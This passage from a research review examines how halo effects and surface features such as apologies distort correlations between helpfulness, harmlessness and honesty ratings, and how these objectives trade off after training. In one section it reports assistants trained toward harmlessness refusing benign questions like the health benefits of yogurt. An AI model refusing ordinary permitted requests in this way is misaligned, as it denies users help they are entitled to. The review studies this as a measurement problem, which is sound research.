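The effect was smaller in realistic comparisons between two models' responses. Adding an apology to every response from one model changed its win rate by more than two points, up or down, for nine of the eleven judges. The largest increase was 15 points. A cheerful closing offer of more help, which Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant included to test for halo, made hardly any difference. Making responses longer without changing their meaning also had little effect. The judges seem to have reacted to signs of refusal rather than to pleasant or elaborate writing.

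These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current judges may make fewer such errors. The problem could remain, though, because real refusals often begin with an apology, so an apology is a useful clue to safety in ordinary data. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), AI judges agreed most on explicit signals such as refusal and less on criteria that depended on context. High agreement between safety judges may therefore arise partly because refusals are easy to spot.

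An apology could make harmlessness and helpfulness appear to conflict. Suppose the two qualities are unrelated, but half the answers begin with an apology, which raises their harmlessness scores by one standard deviation and lowers their helpfulness scores by the same amount. The scores would then have a correlation of −0.20. If half the answers instead used confident prose that raised both scores by that amount, the correlation would be +0.20. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested only safety judgements, so the drop in helpfulness scores is an assumption. It is plausible because refusals strongly lowered the overall scores people gave in Hosking and colleagues' experiment.

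### Do separate calls solve the problem?

Scoring each criterion in a separate call stops one score from influencing the next, because the earlier score isn't in the model's input. It doesn't remove the effect of the apology, which is in the answer each time. In the example above, the correlation would be −0.20 whether the model scored the two criteria together or in separate calls.

Asking one question at a time helps only if the judge applies the criterion it receives. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations while leaving the responses unchanged. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for responses written by Gemma and 32.2% for those written by LLaMA. Some of the unchanged verdicts may have been correct, since a response that never mentions doctors fails both "recommends seeing a doctor" and "advises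 against seeing a doctor". But if many of the others came from the judge's general opinion of the response, asking one question at a time would not have removed that opinion.

Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, found more encouraging evidence that AI judges separate criteria internally. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 scored 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, with a separate call for each criterion. The researchers then looked for features, or patterns of activity in the network, that distinguished summaries experts had rated highly from those they had rated poorly. Each criterion had its own set of features. Crowdworkers had given the same summaries almost interchangeable scores on the four criteria, while the experts had kept the criteria apart. In this respect, the AI judges' internal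 processing was closer to the experts' ratings than to the crowdworkers'.

The scores the judges reported were less impressive. On fluency, both agreed with the experts less than chance would predict (−0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen). Haldar and colleagues suggest the instructions may have contributed, because they told the judges to look for formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. This measure of agreement also falls when a judge is stricter than the experts, so a negative value doesn't necessarily mean the judge ranked the summaries in the wrong order. If lower case reduced every fluency score equally, it wouldn't change the correlation between fluency and other criteria. A surface feature distorts that correlation only when some answers have more of it than others, as with apologies.

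Such features are common in preference data. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict labels from surface form alone. These models reproduced 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets. One of the datasets consists of human votes, so the problem isn't confined to AI judges. Some of the models' success may be legitimate, since a well-organised answer is often better. The paper also found that seven AI judges were better at noticing when a claim became broader than when it became more certain. This is a weakness when judges label honesty, because overconfidence should count against an answer.

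Giving each criterion to a different model may not avoid these problems, because different models make many of the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 most confident errors that Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning, made on datasets with rating scales. The three language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time when they judged one criterion at a time, and 96.8% with the whole rubric. Independent errors would have matched only about half the time. Human raters also disagreed on most of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible. Still, the results make it more likely that Sunkavalli's eleven judges shared impressions that the calibration wrongly counted as essay quality.

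Separate calls are worth using for measuring a trade-off because they remove one source of correlation at a modest cost. To find out how much a surface feature contributes, researchers have to change only that feature. For example, they could collect helpfulness and harmlessness scores for the same answers with and without an added apology, to see whether the apology moves the two scores in opposite directions.

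## How can rater effects be removed from a correlation?

Researchers who already have labels can try to remove the raters' contribution to a correlation by calculation. Most of the methods come from research on job performance and essay marking. Each method relies on an assumption about the raters that may be impossible to confirm from the labels. One of the oldest can produce an apparent trade-off between qualities that don't conflict.

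We can compare the methods using the earlier example, in which halo hides a conflict. Helpfulness and harmlessness each have a variance of 1, and their true correlation is −0.30. The rater's overall impression and each random error have a variance of 0.5. The scores correlate at +0.10, and a good correction should recover −0.30.

### Holding the overall rating constant

If an overall impression causes halo, and raters also gave each response an overall score, it seems natural to compare only responses with the same overall score. Partial correlation does this with a formula. For two criteria x and y and an overall rating z,

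partial correlation = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Frank Landy and colleagues proposed this method for performance ratings in 1980. In the example, it works if the overall rating measures only the rater's impression. Removing that impression leaves a correlation of −0.3 / 1.5 = −0.20, the true correlation weakened by random error.

But an overall rating normally depends on the qualities themselves. Suppose two qualities are unrelated and a rater scores both perfectly, with no halo. The overall rating is the sum of the two qualities plus some noise, and all three parts have a variance of 1. Each quality then correlates 1/√3, or 0.58, with the overall rating, so

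partial correlation = (0 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = −0.5

The correction has created a substantial trade-off. Among responses with the same overall rating, one that is better on the first quality is usually worse on the second, because otherwise its overall rating would have been higher. Selecting responses on the sum of two qualities has the same effect, as described in the section on sampling. With this much noise, the partial correlation is negative unless the true correlation is above about 0.62. Studying only pairs of responses that raters judged equally good overall would cause the same problem.

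*Difficulties in the statistical control of halo* (1982) raised a similar objection soon after Landy's proposal. It argues that the method treats specific ratings as if they should be unrelated to overall performance, and that it inevitably removes some true variance along with the error. Landy, Vance and Barnes-Farrell (1982) replied to the methodological criticisms in *Statistical control of halo* and suggested more accurate ways to estimate what the correlations between criteria should be.

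*Control of Halo Error* (1985) repeats the objection about true variance and suggests treating halo as a suppressor variable in a multiple regression. A suppressor improves a prediction by cancelling irrelevant variation in another predictor. This is a more sensible use of the overall rating because the regression estimates how much of it to subtract. But the regression needs an outcome to predict, and most labelling projects have only the labels.

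### A different rater for each criterion

An individual rater's halo can't connect two scores if they come from different people. Novikova and colleagues collected ratings in separate tasks partly for this reason. In the example, one person's helpfulness scores and another's harmlessness scores have a covariance of −0.3 and a variance of 2 each, so they correlate −0.15. This correlation has the right sign, but random error and each rater's private impression still pull it toward zero.

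Charles Spearman published a correction for this attenuation in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Reliability here is the correlation between two people's scores on the same criterion. In the example, it is 1 / 2 = 0.5 for both criteria. Dividing the measured correlation of −0.15 by 0.5 gives the true value, −0.30.

The correction is easy to misuse. Applying it to two scores from the same rater magnifies the halo, turning a correlation of +0.10 into +0.20. If researchers measure reliability by asking the same rater twice, they get 0.75, because the rater's private impression affects both ratings, and the corrected correlation is only −0.20. Both the correlation and the reliability have to be calculated between different raters.

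The correction also magnifies uncertainty. Dividing by 0.5 doubles the standard error, and if rater agreement is as low as in some of the RankME tasks, a trivial correlation could become a very large one. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, relays a warning that corrected correlations are not suited to significance tests and do not replace precise measurement.

*Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012) tested the use of separate raters on 2,000 school essays. Four groups of raters each scored one quality: the development of ideas, organisation, voice, or conventions such as grammar. A fifth group scored all four. Two raters from each group scored every essay, and the researchers added the two scores together. The last column below shows the result of applying Spearman's formula to the separate raters' scores, using the published agreement between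 raters.

| Qualities | Same raters for both | Separate raters | Separate raters, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Development and voice | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Development and conventions | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Organisation and voice | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Organisation and conventions | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Voice and conventions | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

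Using the same raters raised every correlation by 0.12 to 0.17, whether it was initially high or low. The additive model of halo predicts this pattern. *Correlational bias in observer ratings* (Berman and Kenny, 1976) likewise found, in an experiment on ratings of people, that raters' assumptions about which traits go together biased the correlations by roughly the same amount whatever the actual correlation was.

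The gap between the first two columns is an imperfect measure of halo because Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to groups at random. The raters who scored all four qualities also agreed with each other less closely than the others did. This extra noise would have lowered their correlations, so the gap may understate the halo. If we apply Spearman's formula to these raters' scores anyway, four of the six correlations come out above 1, which is impossible. Schumacker gives reporting such values as 1.0 as one option, but here that would hide a sign that the raters' errors are related.

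The last column also shows how strongly the qualities of an essay correlate without halo from individual raters. Most of the corrected correlations are above 0.7, so halo does not fully explain the high correlations in the first column.

### When raters share an impression

Separate raters help only with impressions that differ from person to person. Suppose that half the variance of the overall impression, 0.25, is common to everyone, perhaps because all the raters like polished prose. Each score still has a variance of 2. But the covariance between one person's helpfulness scores and another's harmlessness scores rises from −0.3 to −0.05, and the covariance between two people's scores on the same criterion rises from 1 to 1.25. The corrected correlation is therefore

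−0.05 / 1.25 = −0.04

The real conflict barely shows in the corrected correlation, and the labels contain no sign of this. Reliability has risen from 0.5 to 0.625, so the project looks better run. If raters shared the whole impression, the corrected correlation would be +0.13.

Averaging many raters' scores has the same limit. With three raters who each score both criteria and share no impression, the averages correlate −0.10, and it takes 26 raters to reach −0.27. If half the impression is shared, the correlation approaches −0.04 as more raters are added. Berman and Kenny (1977), in *Correlational bias*, called another researcher's optimism about averaging unwarranted. Kenny and Berman (1980), in *Statistical approaches to the correction of correlational bias*, gave a formula for the number of raters needed and found that success also depends on how far the raters' assumptions about the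 traits differ from the truth. They recommended a more efficient strategy based on the correlations themselves.

If several people score the same responses on every criterion, researchers can correlate one person's helpfulness scores with another's harmlessness scores instead of using a separate group of raters for each criterion. This removes the effect of private impressions just as well, but it doesn't remove carry-over between questions. If a rater's judgement of helpfulness raises their harmlessness score, that score partly measures helpfulness and will correlate with other raters' helpfulness scores.

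The method also works on preference pairs, such as those in MultiPref. With the example's numbers and no shared impression, two raters would pick the same response on one criterion about 67% of the time, which is close to the agreement in *Safe RLHF*. One rater's helpfulness choice would conflict with another's harmlessness choice in about 55% of pairs. That is close to the 50% expected if the two criteria were unrelated, but it gives a correlation of about −0.29 after correction.

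### Comparing several methods at once

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Researchers can then compare correlations within a method to correlations between methods.

The invented matrix below has three objectives and two methods, a human rater and an AI judge. The true correlations are +0.3 between helpfulness and honesty, −0.3 between helpfulness and harmlessness, and +0.1 between honesty and harmlessness. The human rater has the same impression and error variances as before. The AI judge has a larger impression variance (0.7) and a smaller error variance (0.3), and its impressions are unrelated to the human rater's. The figures in brackets show how consistent each method's scores are when it scores the same responses twice.

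| | Human: helpful | Human: honest | Human: harmless | AI: helpful | AI: honest | AI: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: helpful | (0.75) | | | | | |
| Human: honest | 0.40 | (0.75) | | | | |
| Human: harmless | 0.10 | 0.30 | (0.75) | | | |
| AI: helpful | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.15 | (0.85) | | |
| AI: honest | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | (0.85) | |
| AI: harmless | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | (0.85) |

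Campbell and Fiske gave four tests for such a table:

1. Two methods should agree about the same trait. Here they do, at 0.50.
2. That agreement should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods. The highest of those is 0.15.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method. The human rater passes, but the AI judge doesn't quite, because its helpfulness and honesty scores also correlate 0.50.
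4. The traits should show the same pattern of correlations everywhere. In each part of the table, helpfulness and honesty are the most closely related and helpfulness and harmlessness the least.

The scores pass the fourth test even though helpfulness and harmlessness correlate positively within each method and negatively between methods. Halo raised all the human rater's correlations by 0.25 and all the AI judge's by 0.35, which left their order unchanged. For a question about trade-offs, the correlations' values matter more than their order, so researchers should look at the correlations between methods. Dividing the helpfulness-harmlessness correlation between methods, −0.15, by the agreement between methods, 0.50, again gives −0.30.

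In real data, correlations often depend more on the method of measurement than on the traits being measured. Campbell and Fiske discuss a 1934 study in which students rated each other on courtesy, honesty and other traits, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The students' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, while their ratings of honesty correlated only 0.12 with the test's measure of honesty. Halo probably explains part of this gap, but the test was also unreliable, with reliabilities between 0.28 and 0.42, and a weak second method can make the first look worse than it is.

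The matrix also depends on the two methods having unrelated errors. Campbell and Fiske noted that a negative correlation between traits and a positive correlation between methods could cancel out, leaving a measured correlation of zero. If the human rater and the AI judge both reward confident prose, this could hide a real conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Using two AI judges would be even riskier, because such judges share many errors.

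A difference between methods isn't always an error, as Hoffman and colleagues argued about bosses and subordinates. *Multisource Assessment for Development Purposes* (Batista-Foguet, Saris and colleagues, 2019) recommends keeping such perspectives separate when the aim is to help a manager improve. A doctor and a patient might similarly judge the same medical answer differently because they need different things from it.

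### Models with a general factor

Researchers can also fit a statistical model to all the scores at once. A typical model treats each score as the sum of a trait, a method effect, and random error, and estimates the correlations between the traits. These traits are latent variables, meaning the model infers them from the scores.

Lai and colleagues fitted two such models to their essay scores. The first included traits but no method effects, and the correlations between traits ranged from 0.75 to 1.00. The second added one method effect for the separate raters and another for the raters who scored everything. It fitted much better, and the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.66. The correlation between development and conventions changed most, from 0.75 to −0.11.

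Separate raters' scores for good ideas and good grammar correlated +0.42 before any correction, even though nobody in those groups had scored both. The second model alone could therefore mislead a reader into concluding that the two qualities are unrelated or even conflict slightly. That model also estimated a large method effect for the separate raters, which correlated 0.91 with the effect for the raters who scored everything, a result that Lai and colleagues found odd.

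One explanation is that all the raters responded to the same superficial feature, such as essay length. Another is that some pupils write better than others, and the "method effects" include a good deal of real writing ability. If the second is right, the model removed true covariation, and the −0.11 is the same kind of artefact as the −0.5 from partial correlation.

A better-fitting model can't settle this. In the example with a partly shared impression, the qualities have a variance of 1 and correlate −0.3, and raters share an impression with a variance of 0.25. In another set of responses, the qualities could have a variance of 1.25 and correlate −0.04, with no impression shared between raters. If the private part of raters' impressions and the random error are unchanged, the scores have the same variances and covariances in both cases. More labels of the same kind would make the estimates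 of those variances and covariances more precise, but wouldn't show which case is true.

The dispute over the general factor in job performance has the same source. Viswesvaran and colleagues corrected for halo from individual raters, but their factor would still include any impression that all supervisors share, as well as any real tendency for good workers to be good at everything. For AI responses, a general factor might similarly reflect the ability of the model that wrote them, raters' taste for fluent prose, or both.

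Strauss and Preacher warn that if a model ignores the organisations or other groups people belong to, differences between those groups can also look like a general factor among individuals. Prompts are groups of this kind, so if a model ignores them, differences in their difficulty may look like halo.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, note that models with both traits and methods often fail to produce a solution, or give impossible results such as negative variances, even on data simulated to suit them. Experts disagree about which version of these models is best. Marsh and colleagues return to Campbell and Fiske's matrix, but measure each trait with several questions so that a model can remove random error before researchers compare the correlations. In a labelling project, this would mean replacing "How harmless is this?" with several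 more specific questions. The extra questions don't remove a rater's halo, which affects all of that person's answers, so the correlations between methods still matter most.

### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

Many exam boards use Rasch models to adjust for the raters. The version with several facets, which Eckes and Jin take as their starting point, estimates the chance that a rater gives a score of k instead of k − 1:

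ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality of the response − difficulty of score k on this criterion − severity of the rater

If one rater is one unit more severe than another, their odds of moving up each step of the scale are 37% as high. If the raters' assignments overlap enough, the model can distinguish a strict rater from one who happened to get bad responses.

Adjusting for rater severity removes correlation that comes from pooling generous and strict raters. Suppose the raters in the example also differ in leniency, which has a variance of 0.3 and affects both criteria equally. The pooled scores then correlate +0.22. A perfect adjustment for severity brings the correlation back to +0.10. The sign is still wrong because a rater who is fair on average can still let an overall impression influence every score.

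Adjusting for a single severity per rater can also miss raters who are lenient on one criterion and harsh on the other. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness are unrelated, but half the raters add half a point to every helpfulness score and take half a point off every harmlessness score, while the others do the opposite. The pooled scores correlate −0.20. Every rater has the same average severity across the two criteria, so the adjustment changes nothing. Kelcey, McGinn and Hill (2014) address this in *Approximate measurement invariance in cross-classified rater-mediated assessments* by letting each rater use each criterion differently. In ratings of teachers, they found that raters differed substantially in this way, and that allowing for it made the scores better at predicting students' progress.

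The more basic problem is that the standard model gives each response a single quality for all criteria. An answer that is very helpful and very harmful gets a middling quality, and the conflict appears only as a poor fit between the model and the scores. To estimate a trade-off, researchers need a model with a separate quality for each objective and a correlation between those qualities.

Even models with separate qualities don't always allow those qualities to correlate. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, analysed almost 80,000 scores of Slovenian exam essays. Their model allows a rater's strictness on one criterion to correlate with their strictness on another, but assumes that the essays' qualities are independent, mainly because this made the calculation easier. That was reasonable for a study of raters,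 but it means the model can't show whether content and style are correlated. They also found that inconsistency affected the final scores more than strictness or leniency did, so adjusting for strictness and leniency would leave most of the error.

Standard Rasch statistics are of little use for detecting halo. A common check compares each rater's scores with the model's predictions and gives a value near 1 when they fit as expected. Eckes and Jin explain that halo pushes this value below 1 when the criteria are about equally difficult, but above 1 when their difficulty varies a lot. Jin and Chiu (2022), in *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, therefore built a model that sorts raters into those with halo and those without. In simulations, it classified over 99% of raters correctly, but the simulated raters showed halo exactly as the model defines it. When Eckes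 and Jin later applied the model to real essays, it fitted no better than the ordinary Rasch model.

*Does Rating Time Predict Illusory Halo?* (2026) adds the time raters spend on each score. Labelling platforms can record this at almost no cost, though a quick score could come from a careless rater or an easy case.

### Dividing up the variance

Generalizability theory splits the variance of the scores into parts due to the responses, the raters, the criteria and their combinations. Hoyt and Kerns (1999), in *Magnitude and Moderators of Bias in Observer Ratings*, reviewed 79 generalizability studies and found that rater bias accounted for 37% of the variance on average. This bias includes differences in how raters interpret the scale and disagreements about particular people. Training reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

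Halo has a natural place in this scheme, as the part of the variance that belongs to one rater's view of one response across all the criteria. In the running example, where raters don't differ in severity, the parts are:

| Part of the variance | No shared impression | Half the impression shared |
|---|---|---|
| Response, on all criteria and for all raters | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Response and rater, on all criteria (halo) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
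| Response and criterion, for all raters | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Everything else | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The negative figure in the top row is the covariance between the two criteria across different raters. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, and this one is negative because the qualities conflict. Replacing negative variances with zero, as is common practice, would delete this evidence of a trade-off. Researchers should therefore use the multivariate version of the theory, which estimates covariances between criteria directly and allows them to be negative.

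The last column shows a known weakness of the theory, which is that any impression the raters share counts as a property of the responses. The estimate of halo is therefore half as large, even though the raters' impressions are as strong as before.

### A labelling design for the three objectives

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by planning the correlation analysis before they collect labels. The sizes below are only a suggestion.

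The study would use 300 prompts: 100 ordinary requests, 100 about sensitive subjects such as medicine, and 100 written to provoke harmful responses. Each prompt would have four responses, including poor ones, and the responses to harmful requests would include both well-explained and unexplained refusals. A different group of six raters would score all 120 responses to each set of 30 prompts for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Three questions can be asked in six orders, so the six raters would each get a different order for a given prompt, assigned at random and kept for all four responses. Much later, each rater would score six of the responses again. This would take 60 raters and 22,680 scores.

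| Part of the design | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Several raters score the same responses on every criterion | Agreement on each criterion, and halo from individual raters |
| Random order of criteria | Carry-over or contrast between questions |
| Four responses per prompt | The correlation among possible answers to the same request |
| Some responses scored twice | How much disagreement comes from random slips and how much from raters' stable opinions |
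| One outside measure per objective | Halo that all the raters share |

The analysis starts by subtracting each rater's average score for a prompt from that rater's four scores, separately for each criterion. This removes rater severity without a Rasch model, even if a rater is strict on only one criterion, and leaves the within-prompt differences that matter for a trade-off.

The next step uses only the first question that each rater answered about a response. Two raters start with each criterion, so researchers can correlate helpfulness scores from one pair with harmlessness scores from another. Rater noise pulls this correlation toward zero, and researchers can use the agreement within each pair to correct for that. If the true correlation is −0.3 and raters are as noisy as in the example, the standard error would be about 0.05 for all the prompts and 0.08 for each type of prompt. Repeating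 the calculation with answers to later questions shows how much the earlier questions influenced them. Even the first answers may not be fully independent, because raters soon learn which questions are coming.

Outside measures are expensive, so a project might collect them for only a quarter of the prompts. For helpfulness, it could test whether people complete a task better with the answer than without it. For honesty, specialists could check each factual claim against sources and record whether the answer's stated confidence was justified. For harmlessness, they could count how many dangerous details from a prewritten list appear in the answer. Some of these measures still involve people, but Hoyt and Kerns found negligible bias in ratings of explicit attributes such as counts, and substantial bias where raters had to make inferences.

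These measures can be noisy, as long as their errors have nothing to do with the raters' impressions. Write L for a label and M for an outside measure, with H for helpfulness and S for harmlessness. The size of the true correlation is then

√( r(L_H, M_S) × r(L_S, M_H) / (r(L_H, M_H) × r(L_S, M_S)) )

and its sign is the sign of the two correlations on top. Suppose raters share half their impression, as before, and each outside measure has as much random error as true variance. The correlations on top are both −0.15 and those below are both 0.5, so the result is −0.30, whereas the labels alone gave −0.04. The difference is an estimate of how much the shared impression had hidden.

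The calculation fails if an outside measure responds to the same features as the raters. An AI judge that gives polished prose higher scores would be unsuitable, even if it came from a different company and had no access to the labels. Each measure must also cover the same objective as its label. A count of false claims doesn't measure whether an assistant admits uncertainty, so if raters reward admitting it, a gap between the two results could come from different definitions of honesty instead of halo.

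## Which conflicts remain after training and under measures that need no rater?

A correlation describes answers that already exist. Developers also want to know what happens when they train an assistant on two objectives, and many papers answer with a trade-off curve, also called a Pareto front. The researchers choose a weight w between 0 and 1 and train the assistant to maximise

w × harmlessness score + (1 − w) × helpfulness score

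They repeat this for several weights and plot the average helpfulness and harmlessness of the answers at each. If the curve slopes downward, the assistant gains on one objective only by losing on the other.

The scores usually come from reward models, so the curve can reflect any distortion that the halo effect or the choice of examples introduced into the labels.

### Two reward models with opposite tastes

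*Which Preferences to Train On?* compared two reward models built on GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019. One was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and the other on its harmlessness comparisons. Both scored answers from a Llama 2 model that had not yet been trained for helpfulness or harmlessness. They ordered only 26.0% of answer pairs the same way on Anthropic's prompts, and 26.1% on BeaverTails prompts. Their rank correlations, which compare the answers' positions instead of their raw scores, were −0.652 and −0.657 respectively.

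These scores conflict on 74% of pairs, whereas the human labels in BeaverTails conflict on about 54%. The gap probably comes from the separate conversations in Anthropic's data, which could teach one reward model to mark refusals down and the other to mark them up. The near-identical figures for the two sets of prompts also suggest this. BeaverTails has a larger share of prompts that try to provoke harm, so a conflict that came from the requests should have been stronger there. (The comparison also seems to pool answers to different prompts, whose relative scores the training labels never fixed.)

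In the same paper, assistants trained on such scores with weights that favoured harmlessness refused to answer questions like "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The harmlessness reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a second one that played no part in training penalised them. When the researchers rescored the answers to Anthropic's prompts with new reward models for both objectives, the part of the curve that favoured harmlessness got worse on both, so it showed a worse assistant rather than a trade-off. This did not happen on BeaverTails, where refusing is often the right response.

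Reward models can also learn to reward style. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model from the volunteer project Open Assistant, using 160,800 of Anthropic's pairs. GPT-4 Turbo marked each text for features such as harmlessness and eloquence, and a regression estimated how much each feature added to the reward. Other things being equal, harmless texts scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, but eloquent texts also scored 0.81 points higher than plain ones. Eloquence added 1.40 points in an earlier version of the model that was not trained on Anthropic's labels, so those labels did not create the preference for it. A halo effect in GPT-4 Turbo's own marks may have affected these estimates.

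The Open Assistant model also gave the rejected text a higher score in 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on this dataset. Some of those labels may be wrong, since GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on only 34% of the pairs that the model got wrong both before and after training on Anthropic's data. A curve drawn with such a model therefore contains some errors from both the labellers and the model.

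### Two refusals can conflict

Vu and colleagues count a pair of answers as conflicting whenever two reward models give different answers the higher score, however small the margin. They distinguish informative conflicts, which involve a real choice between objectives, from uninformative ones, which are between answers of the same kind. The table shows their examples for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each difference is the first answer's score minus the second's.

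| Request | Answers compared | Difference in helpfulness | Difference in harmlessness | Vu's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senator's home address | A purported address, and a refusal | +10.09 | −45.38 | Informative |
| Help with a phishing website | A refusal that offers legitimate help, and a bare refusal | +16.87 | −6.19 | Informative |
| A senator's home address | Two refusals with the same ending | −0.25 | +2.69 | Uninformative |
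| How to manipulate people emotionally | Two bare refusals | +1.98 | −2.62 | Uninformative |

The reward models also supplied the training labels, using the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each difference in score into a probability of winning. For the two refusals, the helpfulness label was nearly even, at 56%, but one refusal would win the harmlessness label 94% of the time, although both withhold the address. Labels like these raise the conflict rate without teaching the assistant anything about choosing between objectives. Vu and colleagues give examples but no count, so we can't tell how many of the conflicts in their data are of this kind.

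The phishing example is harder to classify. Offering legitimate help raises the helpfulness score far more than it lowers the harmlessness score, but the answer may not actually be any less harmless. Neither answer, as the paper quotes them, contains a detail that a phisher could use, so a count of dangerous details would be zero for both. The bare refusal also warns that phishing is a serious crime, and the reward model may score answers higher for including warnings.

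Discarding every conflicting pair is not a good solution either. When Vu and colleagues tried it, average reward fell in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets, mostly by small amounts. The conflicting pairs evidently contained useful information, at least for scoring well on the reward models that had labelled them.

### Do conflicting labels predict conflict after training?

If labels measure a real trade-off, pairs of objectives with more conflicting labels should be harder to improve together. Tsoi and Dönmez tested this on seven pairs, each combining helpfulness with another quality. Before preference training, they measured how often the two labels conflicted. They also scored the starting model's answers to 400 prompts on both qualities and correlated the scores. Then they trained assistants with several weightings of the two qualities and checked whether both scores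 had risen. The scores came from ArmoRM, a reward model with separate outputs for 19 qualities.

| Quality trained alongside helpfulness | Labels in conflict | Correlation of scores before training | Weights at which both scores rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 2.7% | +0.98 | All |
| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 6.7% | +0.91 | All |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 20.2% | +0.10 | Two of five |
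| More verbosity (HelpSteer) | 22.6% | −0.16 | One |
| Less verbosity (HelpSteer) | 77.4% | +0.16 | None |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 16.4% | +0.88 | None |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 18.1% | +0.85 | None |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 19.2% | +0.81 | None |

For HelpSteer, which people labelled, the conflict rate correctly predicted the order of the outcomes. For UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, training lowered the score on the second quality at every weight, even though the scores were positively correlated before training.

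The length of the answers explains part of this failure. The UltraFeedback assistants wrote up to about 970 words, and over 95% of their answers repeated a four-word sequence, though long texts often do. When Tsoi and Dönmez had the same assistants answer again with a setting that discourages repetition, the answers were 59% shorter on average and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. By comparison, training at one weight had raised the correctness score in HelpSteer by 0.07. The objectives had not changed between the two sets of answers, so at least part of the apparent conflict came from how the assistants generated text or how ArmoRM scored it.

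There was only one training run per weight, and the two datasets used different starting models, so these results are not enough to conclude that human labels predict training and AI labels don't. UltraFeedback's conflict rates were only weak evidence that training would succeed, because they are close to the rate for complexity, which improved alongside helpfulness at only two weights. The correlations were more misleading. ArmoRM calculates all its scores from the same internal summary of an answer, and its training data included both HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, so its scores could agree partly because the original labels did.

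### What a second round of training does to the first

A developer can train on two objectives one after the other instead of together. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) did this in both orders with Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs on which the assistant leans further toward the labelled winner than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

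| Order of training | First objective, before → after the second round | Second objective, before → after the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 67.0% → 61.4% | 38.1% → 57.8% |
| Anthropic: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 66.1% → 55.4% | 41.1% → 59.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmlessness, then helpfulness | 95.6% → 95.9% | 51.4% → 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpfulness, then harmlessness | 67.3% → 57.4% | 73.5% → 95.4% |
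| UltraFeedback: instruction-following, then honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% | 84.3% → 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instruction-following | 82.4% → 84.1% | 85.8% → 87.9% |

On Anthropic's data, the second round of training undid part of the first, whichever objective came first. The same happened on HelpSteer2, where the objectives were verbosity and coherence. Whether this counts as a trade-off depends on the baseline. Each assistant ended up worse on its first objective than it had been after specialising in it, but compared with the original model, every assistant on all four datasets ended above 50% on both objectives.

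The results for PKU-SafeRLHF depend on the order of training. Helpfulness training left harmlessness intact, but harmlessness training lowered helpfulness by almost ten points. A correlation between labels is the same in both directions, so it could not have predicted this difference. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the harmlessness labels gave a much stronger training signal.

In UltraFeedback, the labels for honesty and instruction-following look almost interchangeable. Training on instruction-following alone gave 84.3% on honesty, slightly more than the 82.4% from training on honesty. Training on honesty also gave a slightly better result on instruction-following than training on instruction-following did. Perhaps answers with one quality really do tend to have the other, but GPT-4 labelled both, and the result would be the same if it had rated each answer on one overall impression.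 These gains therefore don't show that the assistant became more honest.

Bhandari and colleagues also looked for direct opposition between the objectives during training. They compared the direction in which the second objective pushed the model's parameters with the direction in which the first would have pushed them. The two were almost perpendicular in every run, with cosines between −0.007 and +0.028, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. They conclude that the losses probably came from something less direct, such as no longer training on the first objective. This is plausible, but they estimated each direction from small batches of examples, and noise pulls a cosine toward zero just as it does a correlation between ratings. It would help to repeat the second round with data unrelated to either objective. If performance on the first objective fell just as much, the loss would be ordinary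 forgetting.

The accuracy figures also measure only how the assistant ranks texts that were already labelled. An assistant may favour the text labelled as better in most pairs and still write something quite different when a user asks it a question.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness: refusing the right requests

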